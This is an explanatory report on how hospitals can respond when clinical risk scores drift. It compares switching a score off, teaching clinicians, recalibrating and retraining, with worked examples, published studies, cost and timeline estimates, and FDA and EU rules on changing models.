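| Correct the average | new log-odds = a + old log-odds | Risks that are all too high or all too low | a |
| Correct the average and spread | new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds | Also risks that are too extreme or too much alike | a and b |
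| Refit the weights | The weight of each input | A changed relation between patient data and outcome | One number per input |
| Retrain with new inputs or another method | The whole model | Missing information, or a formula too simple for its task | Often hundreds of numbers or more |

Correcting the average or the spread is recalibration. Refitting the weights is already a form of retraining.

In the earlier example, where the outcome rate fell from 10% to 3%, the simplest repair is to move the threshold. Staff who want to act at a real risk of 20% would set it at a score of about 47%. That works for an alert, but a doctor who reads the score itself will still overestimate the risk.

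Correcting the average fixes the number too:

- The correction is a = ln(0.0309 / 0.111) = −1.28.
- A score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85.
- The new log-odds are −0.85 − 1.28 = −2.13, which is a risk of about 11%.

A real hospital can't assume that everything else is equal, so its software finds the value of *a* that makes the corrected risks add up to the number of outcomes that occurred. Estimating even this one number takes a fair amount of data. With 1,000 patients and 30 outcomes, the corrected risk for that patient could plausibly be from 8% to 15%. With 100 patients and three outcomes, the range is roughly 4% to 27%, so the hospital still wouldn't know whether the patient was above the 20% threshold.

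*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the heart's arteries in patients with Kawasaki disease. These swellings occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. The researchers corrected only the model's average predicted risk.

Some scores are right on average but too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group in which 75% have the outcome, and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. If the predictions are 98% and 2%, a = 0 and b = 0.28 would correct both.

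A study of lung surgery in China, *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, applied three successive updates to the same model. Its published weights show what the first two did to individual patients:

| Original risk | Average corrected | Average and spread corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 26% | 34% |

The two corrections give nearly the same estimate for the low-risk patient but differ by 8 points for the high-risk one. Neither changes how patients rank by risk, so the AUC stayed at about 0.69.

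For the third update, the researchers refitted the weights. The AUC rose to 0.703, a gain that could easily be due to chance, and some of the new weights look odd. For example, opening the chest instead of operating through small cuts raised the odds of complications by 64% in the original model but lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. Surgeons may have chosen healthier patients for open surgery, but a small number of complications could also produce this reversal.

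Refitting is still necessary when the relation between patient data and outcome has changed, as with the more sensitive troponin test. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that recalibration works while the model still ranks patients reliably but cannot correct for such a change. An error that varies inconsistently across the range of predicted risks is one warning sign, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

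A more extensive update adds inputs to the model. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives the example of QRISK, the British heart-risk score, whose developers update it every year and added new inputs when QRISK2 became QRISK3. The paper contrasts QRISK with EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death after heart surgery and quickly went out of date because surgical results improved so fast.

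### Errors that recalibration leaves in place

A recalibrated score can be perfectly calibrated but still useless for deciding whom to treat. If a score ranks the new hospital's patients no better than chance, the best value of b is 0, and every patient gets the same predicted risk, the hospital's average of 3%.

Recalibration can also harm a small group while improving the average. Suppose 1,000 patients at the 3% hospital have a score of 30%. The real risk is 11% for 950 of them, but the other 50 are on dialysis and their real risk is 30%. Recalibration lowers the displayed risk to 11% for all 1,000 patients, and about 120 of them (12%) have the outcome. The score looks well calibrated, but the update has moved the dialysis patients below the 20% threshold for treatment.

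To notice this, someone at the hospital would have to think of checking dialysis patients separately. They would then expect about five outcomes among the 50 patients and find about 15.

### Finding out why the score is off

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should find out why a model is miscalibrated before they recalibrate it. Many recalibrate as soon as they find the miscalibration. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts cancer recurrence accurately at Hospital A but is miscalibrated at Hospital B, because pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too.

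One real example concerns a model for prostate cancer. Research studies ask every participant about family history and count even a harmless cancer in an elderly distant relative. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to record only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative who was young. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in ordinary practice than in a study. Adding a constant to every patient's score would not correct this, but a hospital that knows the cause can work out, without collecting new data, whether it has the same problem.

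Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every hospital can check a score for itself. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of those units have fewer than five beds.

Their article is a commentary and doesn't test whether looking for causes leads to more accurate scores. Many of the causes it lists are explanations that researchers proposed after finding the error. A hospital whose score is badly wrong must also treat patients while it investigates. It could reasonably recalibrate the score as a temporary measure, provided that it checks the score again when its practice changes.

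### The smallest update that is enough

Sharon Davis and her colleagues did much of the foundational research on when and how to update models, largely using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) used veterans' hospital admissions to compare seven types of model that predicted kidney injury in hospital and death within 30 days of admission. All seven types maintained their discrimination over time, but their calibration deteriorated.

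Hospitals often update a model on a fixed schedule. *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) presents an alternative, a statistical test for choosing among updates that range from recalibration to refitting. The test favors a simple update unless a more complex one would predict better. It also accounts for the number of new records, since a complex update based on few patients may fit quirks that other patients don't share.

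In simulations, the test's choices mostly matched the kind of shift:

| Simulated change | Usual choice |
|---|---|
| None | No update |
| Mix of patients | No update or a modest recalibration |
| Frequency of the outcome | Correct the average |
| Relation between data and outcome | Refit the model |

With few new records, however, the test sometimes chose a simpler update than later results would have justified.

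Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, compared following the test with never updating and with refitting every year. Following the test usually meant recalibrating occasionally, and it gave better calibration than either alternative. The timing and extent of the updates differed between regression models, random forests and neural networks, so a schedule that suits one model may not suit another.

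Davis's group later combined the test with continuous monitoring of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart catheter procedure. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises the study, which covered about 90,000 procedures on veterans over six years.

| Strategy | Updates | Observed cases per 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None | 75 |
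| Retrain every year | Five retrainings | 94 |
| Monitor and update when needed | One retraining, two recalibrations | 101 |

Either kind of updating removed most of the error, and monitoring did slightly better with fewer changes. The original model predicted too many cases, which made hospitals in most of the department's 18 regions falsely appear to be doing better than expected. With either updated model, 16 regions were doing about as expected and two were doing increasingly badly.

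To update when needed, a hospital has to notice when calibration starts to slip. *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, also from Davis's group, describes a detector that works roughly as follows:

1. It keeps a curve linking predicted risk to observed risk and adjusts it slightly as each new outcome arrives.
2. It tracks the size of the calibration error over a sliding window of recent patients.
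3. When the error has clearly grown, it raises an alarm and suggests which recent records to use for the update.

In simulations, the records suggested for the update came mostly from after the change, which is useful because older records would bias the update towards the old population. But the detector can only work as fast as outcomes arrive, which takes days for a sepsis model and years for a model of ten-year heart risk.

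Tanner (2024) distinguishes this reactive approach from proactive updating, which tests a candidate update whenever new data arrive. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for Covid patients in New York that monitored and updated themselves. The researchers believe such models can quickly correct a loss of accuracy, even one that appears immediately after a model is introduced, though they tested this on past records.

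A detectable change in calibration does not always call for an update. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, using about 370,000 hospital stays. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the AUC did not change detectably, and there was no surge of alerts during the pandemic. The study also calculated the net benefit of acting on the scores:

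net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

where N is the number of predictions and t is the risk at which staff act. At a threshold of 20%, four false alerts cancel out one true one. Net benefit did not change detectably over the years, presumably because the shift moved few patients across the threshold. The sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes with no time of onset, however, so an alert that appeared after the illness had begun still counted as correct.

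### Newer patients or more varied ones?

A hospital that retrains a model has to decide how far back to go in its records. The most recent patients are the most similar to future ones, but there are fewer of them. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies on glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would have more than three long spells of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six successive groups of patients and retrained the model after each group.

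Retraining on all past records gave the highest and steadiest AUC. Retraining on only the latest group of records gave less steady results and larger differences in accuracy between groups defined by sex, age, and caregivers' education and income. Not updating the model was usually worse than retraining on all the records, but it was not always the worst strategy.

The latest group did badly mainly because its records came from only about 15 to 30 young people, each contributing many weeks. The fourth strategy used a random sample of about the same size, drawn from all past groups and so covering many more young people. It did roughly as well as using everything, so the number of records was not the main problem. A large hospital with thousands of recent patients might not have this difficulty. Old records could also do more harm after a sudden change like Covid than they did here.

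### Sepsis models trained on local records

The second version of Epic's sepsis model lets each hospital train it on its own records. This is probably the largest real-world use of local retraining for a risk score. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

Wong and colleagues ran the old version of the model silently alongside the new one at four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

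It is unclear how much of that improvement came from local training, because Epic had also replaced a regression formula with a large set of decision trees and dealt with earlier criticisms of the model's design. All four health systems had trained the new version locally before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not measure how it would have performed without that training. A fair test would use the same patients to compare the new version with and without local training.

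Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) examine one locally trained version more closely in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston, trained the model on about 250,000 hospital visits from early 2023. It then ran the model for nearly six months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis used in training, and the researchers detected no decline during those months.

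That AUC is inflated because two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC also depended on how sepsis was defined. With the same model and patients, it was 0.85 and 0.94 under two other common definitions.

Local training did not make the score a usable probability either. Read as a percentage, the score differed from the observed risk by about 5 percentage points on average, even though only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital that wants clinicians to read the score as a risk would still have to recalibrate the model after retraining it.

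### New inputs and the patients who lack them

A hospital may retrain a model to add information such as blood tests, but some patients won't have had those tests. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied what happens to these patients, using 78,475 emergency department visits at one American hospital and 100,000 at another. Three hours after each patient arrived, the model predicted whether they would be admitted, and the 20% of patients with the highest scores went on an alert list.

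The researchers compared two updates. One retrained the model on its old inputs, and the other also added laboratory results.

| Admitted patients on the list | Old inputs | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, patients without results | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital, patients without results | 22.6% | 4.9% |

After the update added laboratory results, the list included more admitted patients in total, and measured calibration improved. The update would therefore have passed an overall check, even though it removed nearly all untested patients from the list.

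One possible reason is that the old and new inputs partly measure the same thing. A fast pulse and a high lactate may both indicate a serious infection, so a model that has both gives the pulse less weight. If a patient's blood hasn't been tested, only the pulse can raise the score. Doctors also tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so the absence of a test indicates lower risk on average, even though some untested patients are sick and still waiting for one.

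Separate thresholds for patients with and without results solved most or all of the problem. In a preplanned test at the second hospital, the list with two thresholds caught nearly as many admitted patients without results as ordinary retraining did, and still caught more admitted patients overall. Moving thresholds can therefore be a useful addition to a much larger update. The study simulated all of this on stored records, and hospital admission is only a rough sign of serious illness.

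### When a useful score spoils its own records

Retraining relies on the new records to show how dangerous each patient's condition was. But if clinicians acted on the score and prevented the outcome, the records show that the patient did well, even if the condition was dangerous.

Suppose a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk of death is above 20%, and the treatment halves that risk. The score is perfectly calibrated at first.

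| | 1,000 patients at 18% risk | 1,000 patients at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extra treatment | No | Yes |
| Deaths in the new records | 180 | 150 |
| Risk according to the retrained model | 18% | 15% |
| Deaths if staff follow the retrained model | 180 | 300 |

The retrained model assigns the sicker patients a lower risk than the healthier ones and recommends extra treatment for neither group. If staff follow it, 150 more patients die. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk had the same error. In that case the doctors had been following their own judgment, whereas here the old score has distorted the records.

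Recalibration can go wrong in the same way. The old score predicted 300 deaths in the high-risk group and 150 occurred, so the hospital might conclude that the predicted risks are too high and halve them. A drift detector could raise an alarm for the same reason. The hospital can't tell from the counts alone whether the score overestimated risk or clinicians prevented deaths by acting on it.

Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated this in a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes how they used 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission to intensive care, as ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to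 be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports. The simulation covered three situations, with these results according to HealthDay (2023):

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model for death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds one for death | The model for death loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
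| The hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model raises no alarm. In the first two situations, the researchers set the models to catch 90% of patients with the outcome, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms. If specificity started at 80% (an invented figure), losing 9% to 39% of it would leave 73% to 49%. Among 100 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 20 to between 27 and 51.

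The second situation is the hardest for a hospital to notice. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records skew a model that nobody has used before. The team building it may not know that another score influenced those patients' care.

In a simulation, the size of the damage depends on how often clinicians are assumed to follow the score and how well their treatment is assumed to work. The danger is greatest for the scores that help patients most, because they change the recorded outcomes most. In the emergency department trial of a mortality score described earlier, care was similar whether or not physicians saw the score, so retraining on those patients would probably do little harm.

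Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a model's predictions have affected, and that government agencies issue guidelines. Without such a record, nobody can later identify the cases the model influenced. But leaving those cases out of the training data would also remove most high-risk patients, because clinicians act mostly on high scores. The next model would then be weakest for high-risk patients, for whom its predictions matter most.

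The researchers also suggest basing predictions on freshly gathered data, but acknowledge that this can be costly or impractical. A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham provides some of this data, because clinicians never saw the scores and so the model could not have changed the outcomes. Silent trials work best before a hospital introduces a score, because hiding a helpful score that clinicians already rely on, in order to collect cleaner records, means withholding a useful warning.

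Using a score can also make it look more accurate than it is. Sepsis researchers often identify cases by whether staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient then counts as a case that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues considered this risk in their own study and were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates did not change when the new version came into use, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one.

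### Habits learned from the old score

Clinicians who have used a score for years have some sense of which numbers are worrying and which alerts they can ignore. An update can make that experience misleading. At two emergency departments, the first version of Epic's sepsis model set off an alert at a score of 6, while the thresholds tested for the second version were much higher. Both versions use a scale from 0 to 100, so a nurse can't tell from the number alone that its meaning has changed.

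Even an update that leaves average accuracy unchanged can alter the scores of individual patients. Siddappa and colleagues cite a study in which retraining a model on the same data changed patients' predictions but not the AUC. They also describe a measure of how far an update preserves what the old model got right:

compatibility = pairs that both models rank correctly / pairs that the old model ranked correctly

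Suppose the old and new models each rank 1,000 pairs of patients, where one patient in each pair had the outcome and the other did not. The old model ranks 800 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 850 correctly. If compatibility is 0.95, the new model still ranks 760 of those 800 pairs correctly and adds 90 others, but it gets 40 pairs wrong that the old model got right. Clinicians may have learned to trust the score for the patients in those 40 pairs.

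There is very little evidence about how clinicians respond to such changes. Siddappa and colleagues cite earlier work on whether AI updates fit users' expectations, but they did not test any clinicians. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy but not how staff interpreted the new scores.

When each version of the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the new one. A nurse who had learned to dismiss the old alerts and kept doing so after the update would dismiss almost twice as many real cases per hundred alerts.

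## What does each remedy cost, and how soon does it work?

A better sepsis model helps patients only after the hospital has tested and released it, and clinicians may keep following the old one for months. Switching the score off takes a few hours, but patients then lose any benefit it still provided. No published study seems to have compared flags, teaching and updating on the same score, so any comparison has to combine a few published costs with estimates.

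### What hospitals have spent

Duke University's health system paid $217,138 to validate one application and build it into clinical work, according to *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017). The application finds patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. The paper estimates that spreading it to every US multihospital system would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times as much. This implies each new system would have to repeat most of the work.

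The most detailed account of staff time comes from Stanford. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022), the team checked two models that predict death within a year, which doctors use to decide when to discuss end-of-life care. The audit covered primary care, cancer wards and general hospital medicine, and took an average of 115 hours of work in each:

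| Task | Average hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing data | 48 |
| Asking clinicians for their judgments | 24 |
| Organising chocolates as a reward for replying | 24 |
| Working out how many patients were needed | 15 |
| Presenting the results | 1 |

(The table leaves out some smaller tasks, and not every setting needed every task.)

Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* gives 115 hours for auditing both models, but the total for the three settings was 344 hours. Lu and colleagues think they could repeat the audit in about 75 hours per setting, because they would not have to write the code again. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $7,500 per setting. The original audit took 8 to 10 calendar months, partly because the team had to wait for busy clinicians to reply.

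A hospital can't teach clinicians about an error, or correct it through recalibration or retraining, until it has measured the error with an audit of this kind. Switching the score off doesn't require an audit, and neither does a flag that only compares a patient's data with the training population.

Other published figures are less useful. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean study of a model that predicts death in intensive care, uses a cost of about $890 per admission. The developer supplied that figure, an assumption based on Korean insurance payments for remote monitoring devices. Those payments are about $54 a day, so $890 would cover 16 days. *FLARE* (2026), which estimates the cost of software that finds blocked brain arteries on scans, prices staff time from assumed minutes per task and leaves out computing costs. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient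 Safety*, a review, found that formal economic evaluations are rare and that cost-effectiveness models often omit retraining and monitoring, which makes the savings look too large.

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of teaching clinicians where a score fails. At a hospital where 300 clinicians use the score, a half-hour lesson would take roughly 150 hours of their time, or $15,000 at $100 an hour. If a fifth of them leave each year, teaching their replacements would take another 30 hours a year.

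After setup, the main burden of flags is the time clinicians spend on needless ones. With hourly checks, the 20-bed unit in the earlier example had 24 needless flags a day, which would take 146 hours a year at a minute each. Checking each patient once per stay would reduce that to under two hours a year.

### Noticing that the score has failed

The longest delay can be the time before anyone notices that a score is failing. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, a model that reminds cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life care became 7 percentage points worse at predicting death during the pandemic. Staff discovered the decline through a routine check. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the problem, said in a KFF Health News article published by Scientific American that the model had failed to prompt hundreds of these conversations. Missing reminders are harder for doctors to notice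 than a surge of false alarms, which Michigan's nurses noticed within weeks.

Many hospitals don't monitor the models they use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, most of them without continuous checks for drift. Developers seldom plan for monitoring either. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

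Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use statistical tests with a known rate of false alarms. The rate matters because hospitals check repeatedly. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a stable score has a 93% chance of setting off at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93). Each false alarm could lead to an unnecessary investigation.

Monitoring also takes staff time. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* describes weekly reviews at UW Health in Wisconsin. If five people each spent an hour on every review, the total would be 260 hours a year, more than twice the hours spent on the average Stanford audit.

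Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that every hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and at regular intervals afterwards. The usual practice is external validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was built. Youssef and colleagues object that success at one hospital in one year is weak evidence that the model will work at another hospital or in a later year, especially if it uses data about how staff deliver care. They doubt that a model for hospital readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 for its first sepsis model, based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64.

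The argument about the risk is convincing, but it comes from an opinion piece that doesn't estimate how much work audits would take. If a hospital audited 20 scores once a year and each audit took 75 hours, it would need 1,500 hours, most of one person's working year. Small hospitals would also have too few patients for the audits to give precise results.

A hospital can estimate whether a validation study is worth the effort. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) defines the study's value as the hospital's expected gain in net benefit, which is true alerts minus a penalty for false ones.

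Suppose a hospital thinks a score has a 70% chance of a net benefit of 0.010 and a 30% chance of doing harm, with a net benefit of −0.010.

- If the hospital uses the score without checking, the expected net benefit is 0.7 × 0.010 − 0.3 × 0.010 = 0.004.
- If a perfect study revealed the truth, the hospital would use the score only if it helped, and the expected net benefit would be 0.7 × 0.010 = 0.007.

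The study is worth at most the difference, 0.003, equivalent to three more true alerts per 1,000 patients with no extra false ones. At 50 patients a day, that is about 55 more true alerts a year, which would easily justify 75 hours of work. A real study is worth less because it has a limited number of patients and may give the wrong answer. If the hospital were already 99% sure that the score helped, even a perfect study would be worth only 0.0001, or about two true alerts a year.

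### From the shift to the new model

Suppose a score predicts death within 30 days, 3% of patients die in that time, and the hospital wants data on 100 deaths before it updates the model. It needs about 3,300 patients. At 50 patients a day, that takes 67 days, and the hospital must then wait another 30 days to learn whether the last of them survived.

| Days needed | Recalibration | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
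| Seeing 3,300 patients | 67 | 67 |
| Waiting for the last outcomes | 30 | 30 |
| Fitting the model | 2 | 14 |
| Silent testing | 0 | 97 to 180 |
| Approval and release | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 113 | 238 to 321 |

The times for fitting and approval are estimates. A silent test, in which the scores are hidden from clinicians, adds 97 days if it runs until another 100 patients have died. In practice, silent tests can take longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test covering 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, and the one at Mass General Brigham took nearly as long. The table assumes that recalibration needs no silent test, because it changes only one or two numbers and the hospital can check them on records it has set aside.

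The 97 days are counted from the day the patients change, so noticing the change within that time adds no delay. A hospital that checks its scores only once a year will notice after six months on average. By then it already has enough outcomes to make the repair, so the infrequent checks have caused the delay.

A smaller hospital with 10 patients a day would need 333 days to see as many patients, and recalibration would take just over a year.

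One way to shorten the wait is to accept a less precise correction. In the hospital where a score of 30% should be 11%, 100 outcomes put the corrected risk between about 9% and 13%. With 30 outcomes, the range was 8% to 15%, still well below the 20% threshold for treatment. The hospital would have 30 outcomes after 50 days, rather than the 97 needed for 100, so it could make a provisional correction at that point and refine it later.

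Another option is to replace the outcome with one that can be measured sooner. Instead of waiting to see who died, Lu and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if the patient died within one or two years, and counted "no" as a prediction of death. But a review of 16 studies found that this question identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who died. When one of the Stanford models flagged only 2 of 22 Hispanic cancer patients whom doctors expected to die, it was unclear from the audit whether the model's estimates were too low or the doctors' were too high.

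A hospital can also start from a related model. Youssef and colleagues cite a study that adapted a general model of patient deterioration to Covid using a small amount of data from the first weeks of the pandemic.

### Turning the score off for a while

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* lists temporary deactivation as one possible response to unexpected events such as a new disease. Michigan chose this response in April 2020. A hospital can deactivate a score without data or the vendor's help, as long as a committee has the authority to decide quickly.

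Under the net benefit formula, an alert does more good than harm, compared with treating nobody, if the share of alerts that are true is higher than the risk at which staff want to act. If staff want to act at a 20% risk, more than one alert in five has to be true. In practice the standard should be higher, because clinicians would recognise some of the sick patients without an alert.

Switching off a score that still works for most patients can do harm. COMPOSER, the sepsis model in San Diego, was associated with about 22 fewer deaths than expected over five months. If that estimate is right, about one more patient would die each week without it. Raising the alert threshold is as quick as switching the score off, and it keeps the warnings for patients with the highest scores. A hospital that doesn't yet have outcome data could raise the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal.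 That would relieve the staff, but the hospital couldn't be sure the remaining alerts were the right ones.

The software should keep calculating scores while the display is off so that the hospital can see when the score becomes reliable again. As in any silent test, the new records will also be better for retraining.

### A cheap correction or an expensive refit

Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues (2024), in *Some models are useful, but when?*, treat updating as an investment decision. The owner of a model can keep it, recalibrate it with a few new outcomes, or refit it. Recalibration is cheap, but nobody knows in advance how much of the error it will remove. Refitting removes the effect of the drift but uses up money that could have paid for data. Their rule gives each option a value:

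value = −(expected error) − (λ / 2) × (variance due to chance) − (θ / 2) × (variance due to unknown drift)

A large λ means the owner dislikes results that vary by chance, and a large θ means the owner dislikes not knowing how far the model has drifted. Refitting has no drift term, so a large θ favours it. Few hospitals could choose these numbers directly. Hoffman and colleagues suggest setting them so that the rule has less than a 5% chance of recommending an update just after training, when the model should need none.

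The main example is a data centre forecasting its electricity costs in New South Wales, whose grid merged with a neighbouring state's in 1997. The company has $4,800 to spend. Refitting costs $4,000, which leaves enough for only eight new price measurements at $100 each. Under the rule, the company would recalibrate before the merger and refit after it. Over one month with a bill of about $33 million, the forecasts were wrong by a total of $1.26 million with the old model, $0.84 million after recalibration and $0.41 million after refitting.

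By 2011, the rule also favoured refitting Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches. Its estimates went badly wrong shortly afterwards.

Hospitals should be careful about borrowing the rule. It is designed to estimate an overall relationship, such as how demand responds to price, whereas a risk score has to be right for individual patients. The rule also assumes that a refitted model will be as accurate as the old one was when new, which is unlikely if the hospital has only 100 new outcomes. The costs differ too. Computing is expensive for very large models, but refitting a risk score with 40 inputs costs almost nothing, and most of the money is spent on testing it.

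The closest thing to a direct cost comparison of model updates uses bank loans. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested several update schedules on 1.35 million loans, with a yearly decision from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of one unit to each recalibration and five to each retraining, so yearly recalibration cost 9 units in total and yearly retraining cost 45. Updating only when the data had shifted cost about 73% less than retraining every year. Under that policy, the model's accuracy and calibration also varied less from year to year, but it ranked borrowers slightly less well.

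The saving depends on the assumed 5-to-1 ratio. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the policy's thresholds using data from the whole period, which nobody would have had in 2010. They judged the policies by how much performance fluctuated, so a consistently bad model would score well. For hospitals, the result adds modest support to the finding by Davis's group that updating when needed works at least as well as updating every year.

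### Who is allowed to change the model

A hospital can usually switch a score off, teach its staff and move the threshold without the vendor's help. Lu and colleagues note that Epic suggests thresholds of 15% and 45% for its end-of-life model but lets customers set their own. A hospital may also be able to show a corrected risk next to the vendor's score. Only the vendor can change the weights of a proprietary model, unless it offers local training, as Epic does with the second version of its sepsis model.

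Lack of access to old scores can limit even an audit. At Stanford, Epic's model made new predictions every day, but the audit team couldn't retrieve past ones and had to use those from a single day in each setting. A hospital that wants to recalibrate should therefore confirm, preferably before it signs the contract, that it can store every score.

Vendors may need permission for changes. In the United States, the FDA regulates software that legally counts as a medical device, a definition that excludes some software. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get changes approved in advance. The plan has three parts:

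1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, testing and releasing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make any change the plan covers without a new submission. Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, the second part should cover data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. A plan could presumably allow yearly recalibration by a fixed method. The guidance also explains which changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). If the vendor has no plan and the change requires a new submission, the review time is added to the 238 to 321 days in the timeline.

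The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about who makes the change. Anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance, which could include a hospital that alters a vendor's model, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. If the device needed outside certification, the certifying body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The EU's AI Act resembles the American plan in that a change the provider planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. The Act's requirements were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

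### The remedies side by side

The table is for the hospital with 300 clinicians, 50 patients a day and a 3% death rate.

| Remedy | Set-up cost | Running cost | Who must act | First effect | What goes wrong meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the score off | A few hours | No staff time, but the score's benefit is lost | Hospital committee | Same day | Clinicians miss some patients the score would have found |
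| Teaching | Audit (75 to 115 hours*) and 150 hours of lessons | 30 hours a year | Every clinician | About 3 weeks after the audit | Untaught staff follow bad scores |
| Flag | Weeks of programming | 2 to 146 hours a year per 20-bed unit | Vendor or hospital programmers, then clinicians each time | 1 to 3 months | Unusual patients get scores without a warning |
| Recalibration | Audit (75 to 115 hours*) | 75 hours per check* | Hospital analysts, sometimes the vendor | About 4 months | Risks stay too high or too low |
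| Retraining | Up to $217,138* | Monitoring and repeat tests | Vendor or a data science team | 8 to 11 months* | All the score's errors continue |

(* Based at least partly on a published figure. The other costs and times are estimates.)

The figure for retraining is the cost of Duke's first installation. A hospital that already has the data connections should pay less.

### What would change the ranking

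The best choice depends on how much of the error each remedy removes, and nobody has measured that for all of them on the same score. The following example uses invented effects. Suppose a shift has made the score cause two wrong decisions a day, while it still prevents one that clinicians would otherwise make. Teaching removes 25% of the wrong decisions from day 21 (assuming the hospital already knows the error), recalibration removes 75% from day 113, and retraining removes 90% from day 321.

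| Remedy | Wrong decisions avoided in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 364 | 1,094 |
| Teaching | 172 | 537 |
| Recalibration | 378 | 1,473 |
| Retraining | 79 | 1,393 |
| Switch off until recalibrated | 490 | 1,585 |

With these numbers, retraining doesn't overtake recalibration for 3.7 years, and by then the patients may well have changed again. But if the relation between patient data and outcome has changed, recalibration might remove only 25% of the errors, and retraining would overtake it after about 13 months.

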